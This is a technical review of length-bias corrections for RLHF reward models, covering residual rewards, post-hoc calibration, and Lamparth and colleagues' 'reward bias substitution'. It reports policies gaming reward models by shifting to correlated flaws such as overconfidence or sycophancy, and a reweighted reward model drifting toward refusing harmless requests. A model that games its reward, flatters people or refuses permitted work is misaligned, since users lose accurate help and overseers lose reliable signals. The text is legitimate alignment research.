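*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) writes a robot's reward as r⁰ + r′. The prior r⁰ is available before anyone gives a preference. It can be a hand-written rule about distances, a reward function that a language model wrote as code, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The residual r′ is a small network, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum while the prior stays fixed. This reward training is a product of experts with a frozen partner, but the robot then trains on r⁰ + r′ rather than on r′ alone.

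Keeping the prior helped in simulation. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while using the same reward as a fixed prior reached 100%. Across eight tasks with ten random seeds each, the versions with a prior generally learned faster than a standard method that learned its reward from preferences alone.

Residual reward methods keep the partner and debiasing methods drop it because they differ in how far they trust the preferences. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, a script generated the preferences from the task's true reward, so a reward that fitted the preferences was correct, and the residual corrected the prior wherever it conflicted with them. Developers add a length model because they think the annotators' choices are partly wrong. Keeping it in reinforcement learning would train the policy on q + 0.5ℓ,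 the biased reward they started with.

In the robot case, r′ has almost nothing to learn where the prior already predicts the preferences, so a robot trained on r′ alone would receive rewards for the corrections and little for reaching the button. A reward model has the same problem, to a lesser degree, whenever its bias model has accounted for something users want.

Developers could also keep a fraction k of the bias model and reward the policy with r + k·b. In the worked example, k = 0.37 gives exactly q. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a related test, which applies a growing fraction of a correction, trains a policy at each step and plots the true quality. If some partial correction beats none, the full correction went too far. They run the test at a fixed β, which gives the wrong answer in this example. At β = 1, quality falls steadily from 1.20 to 0.88 as more of b is removed, so no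 partial correction seems to help. At equal KL divergence, quality peaks at 1.28 with 63% of b removed. The test therefore needs rescaled rewards and a measure of true quality, which the preference data don't supply.

### Subtracting a length curve after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects reward scores for length without a second model during training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) scores a large batch of responses with a finished reward model, fits a smooth curve of score against length in characters, and subtracts the curve's value from each score. The curve comes from locally weighted regression, which fits a short straight line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor and needs no preference labels.

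On the benchmark RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. A fixed penalty per character raised scores by 2.18 points on average. Huang and colleagues also used calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs for DPO, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval improved in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried.

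The derivation assumes that, given the lengths of two responses, their expected true quality is the same. The worked example breaks this assumption because its longer responses tend to be better. The fitted curve would therefore leave q − 0.4ℓ, the same over-correction that least squares produced earlier.

A frozen bias model predicts the annotators' choices from length, while a curve fitted afterwards predicts the reward model's scores from length. The curve therefore captures any bias towards length that came from the reward model's pretraining, which a product of experts would leave in place. The curve is also easy to scale down or remove. But it can only shift scores by length, and it can't change what the reward model learned about content while using length to help predict the annotators' choices.

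### Reward bias substitution

Each of these corrections changes one term of the reward, but the policy learns from the whole reward. In what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, a correction removes the reward for one unwanted feature, and the policy then exploits another that is correlated with it. Their argument starts from two properties of reward models: unwanted features such as length, flattery and a confident tone partly predict quality, and these features are correlated with each other.

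Training can shift a feature that the reward model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the reward model uses. Suppose the worked example has a third feature, how confident an answer sounds, to which neither the annotators nor the reward models give any weight. Confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length and is unrelated to quality. At β = 1, the policy trained on the sum sounds 0.15 standard deviations less confident than the starting model, because it writes longer answers. The policy trained on the main model sounds 0.09 standard deviations more confident than the starting model.

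If developers lower β to make up for the smaller spread of the main model's scores, they also increase the effect of each remaining weight, by a factor of about 1.39 here, including the weights on any flaws that the bias model didn't capture.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it.

| True quality of the answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature shifts |
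|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction can fall in different cells of the table depending on whether the length effect was fitted to human choices or a language model's choices.

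In the worked example, the classification depends on scale even though the main model stays the same. At β = 1, quality falls from 1.20 to 0.88 and confidence rises, which is harmful substitution. At equal KL divergence, quality rises from 1.20 to 1.23 and confidence still rises, which is contaminated success. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can change the category, so they want the spread of the scores reported.

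### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of test pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or over-correction. This holds even if the scorer knows the true quality of every test response and the value of every feature.

The proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the test set, the reward model, the correction and β fixed. Suppose the correction removes a length term of weight 1 at β = 1. Average quality then changes by the negative of the correlation between length and quality among the starting policy's answers, and average confidence changes by the negative of the correlation between length and confidence. Four starting policies with made-up correlations give four outcomes.

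| Length and quality | Length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Over-correction |

Every test score is the same in all four rows because the test responses are the same. The rows differ in how the features occur together in the text the policy writes, and a fixed test set contains none of that text.

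This statement is about what can happen, so test scores can still be useful on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models of varying label noise, in which RewardBench accuracy predicted how well the resulting policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Those are fairly good predictions, but they concern reward models that differ in overall quality. A bias correction can change what a model rewards while barely changing its accuracy, as FiMi-RM did on the Anthropic test pairs.

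A companion theorem shows that the categories can be told apart if the evaluation includes answers from the policies before and after the correction. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since the categories depend only on how those answers differ in quality and in unwanted features. The practical difficulty is that someone has to measure true quality and list the unwanted features, and a policy can still exploit a feature that isn't on the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a best-of-N test or a short reinforcement learning run from at least two unrelated starting models, measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

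### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues' main experiment shows what substitution may look like in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with GRPO for 600 steps against an open reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four training runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the policies on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right.

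| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
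| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. At λ = 8, the policy was wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so ordinary RLHF does not explain them. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

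The fall in accuracy is better established than that explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the extra calibration error comes from wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident. They infer it from other work, in which reward models scored hedged answers lower even when they were correct. A length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedging takes words. They didn't measure refusals either. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, which reflects variation across the four runs, and the experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

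An independent audit of the same reward model makes some form of substitution plausible. It tested 17 attributes by rewriting responses without changing their length, and found 10, including invented supporting details, that the reward model scored higher but a strong language model judged worse. Confidence was not among the attributes the audit identified, so the audit shows that the reward model had other flaws to exploit, but not that this policy exploited them.

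### How far this carries over to a dropped bias model

That experiment used no bias model, but dropping a frozen length model fits the theory of Lamparth and colleagues, because it subtracts a length term from the fixed score r + b. The theory fits less well for joint training and for bias models that read the whole text, since these change what the main model learns in ways that no single subtraction describes. In discussing DPO, Lamparth and colleagues say that their categories still apply to methods that change the training loss or the data. They expect the negative result about test sets to extend to those methods too, but don't prove it.

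The size of the effect carries over less well. At λ = 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens added 2.7 points to its reward, and the policy ended with answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Training on the reward model alone had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so the penalty did much more than cancel the length bias. At λ = 4, answers returned to roughly their original length and accuracy was 0.52 (interval 0.47 to 0.57), a change not clearly different from zero. In the PPO experiments of Shen and colleagues, every policy trained on the main model still wrote longer answers than its starting model, so none reached the range in which the length penalty did clear damage. A main model that strongly over-corrects could push a policy into that range.

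Closer evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment on reward models, which also changed how much each training pair counts. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reweighted model's accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy version of one part of RM-Bench, in which the right choice is to comply with a harmless request. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. Reweighting made these pairs count for less, and the model moved towards short refusals.

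When a product of experts includes a length model, every pair won by the longer response has less influence on the main model, whether that response was padded or was the only one that answered the question. Whether the main model then scores refusals higher depends on how many other pairs train it to penalize refusing harmless requests. A developer can easily check this by scoring matched pairs of refusals and answers before and after training.

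### Published corrections under best-of-N sampling

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One is the length curve of Huang and colleagues. The other finds a direction in the reward model's last hidden layer that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. Each reward model picked the best of several answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, with and without each correction. The win rates compare the corrected picks with the original ones, using AlpacaEval's adjustment for length.

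| Reward model | Length correlation within prompts, original | After curve | After removing direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
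| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The model in the second row already scored shorter answers slightly higher, and both corrections made its picks worse. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this kind of reversed bias in recent reward models to developers curating the training data for length. A correction that assumes a bias towards long answers can do harm when the bias is small or reversed. However, the size of the correlation is a poor guide to the win rate. After the curve correction, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest correlation in the table, but its picks still improved by a little over a point.

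Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases in preference learning and found none that reports enough to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these is the paper by Bu and colleagues on adaptive length correction, though the decline they discuss there came from a baseline that balanced the training data by length. Twelve others report better policies but don't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen don't measure the quality of a policy's answers in a way that allows a classification.

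The five do not include Shen and colleagues' product of experts or ODIN. The papers on both methods report judges' preferences and answer lengths but no measurements of confidence or sycophancy, so by the survey's criteria their success could be either clean or contaminated.

### Length inside the main model

A network can still represent length even if its reward ignores it. In the worked example with the frozen length model, the main model must compute length in some form to learn q − 0.29ℓ. Where joint training leaves the main model with a weight of zero on length, the earlier layers may still represent length without the last linear layer using it.

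Removing a length direction from the last hidden layer moved the correlation between score and length towards zero in all five ordinary reward models tested. This suggests that those models represented length in a form that a linear layer could read, and that their scores depended on it. The experiment didn't cover main models trained beside a bias model. A useful comparison would fit the same kind of direction in a main model and in an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, then check how much each model's scores change after removing it.

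A network that reads a whole response can hardly avoid encoding its length, and it needs that information to judge whether an answer is too long for its question. Finding length in the representation would therefore not be a fault in itself, but it creates a risk when the reward model is changed later. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the main model on new preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and without the bias model. If the annotators of those pairs also favour longer answers, a small change to the last layer is enough to bring the length bias back.

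A policy can expose the same weakness without any further training of the reward model. The main model may rely little on length because some parts of the network favour it and others oppose it, and its training enforces that balance only on answers like those in the preference data. As the policy's answers become longer or change in style, the two effects may stop cancelling. Scoring padded copies of the policy's answers at intervals during reinforcement learning would show whether they still cancel.
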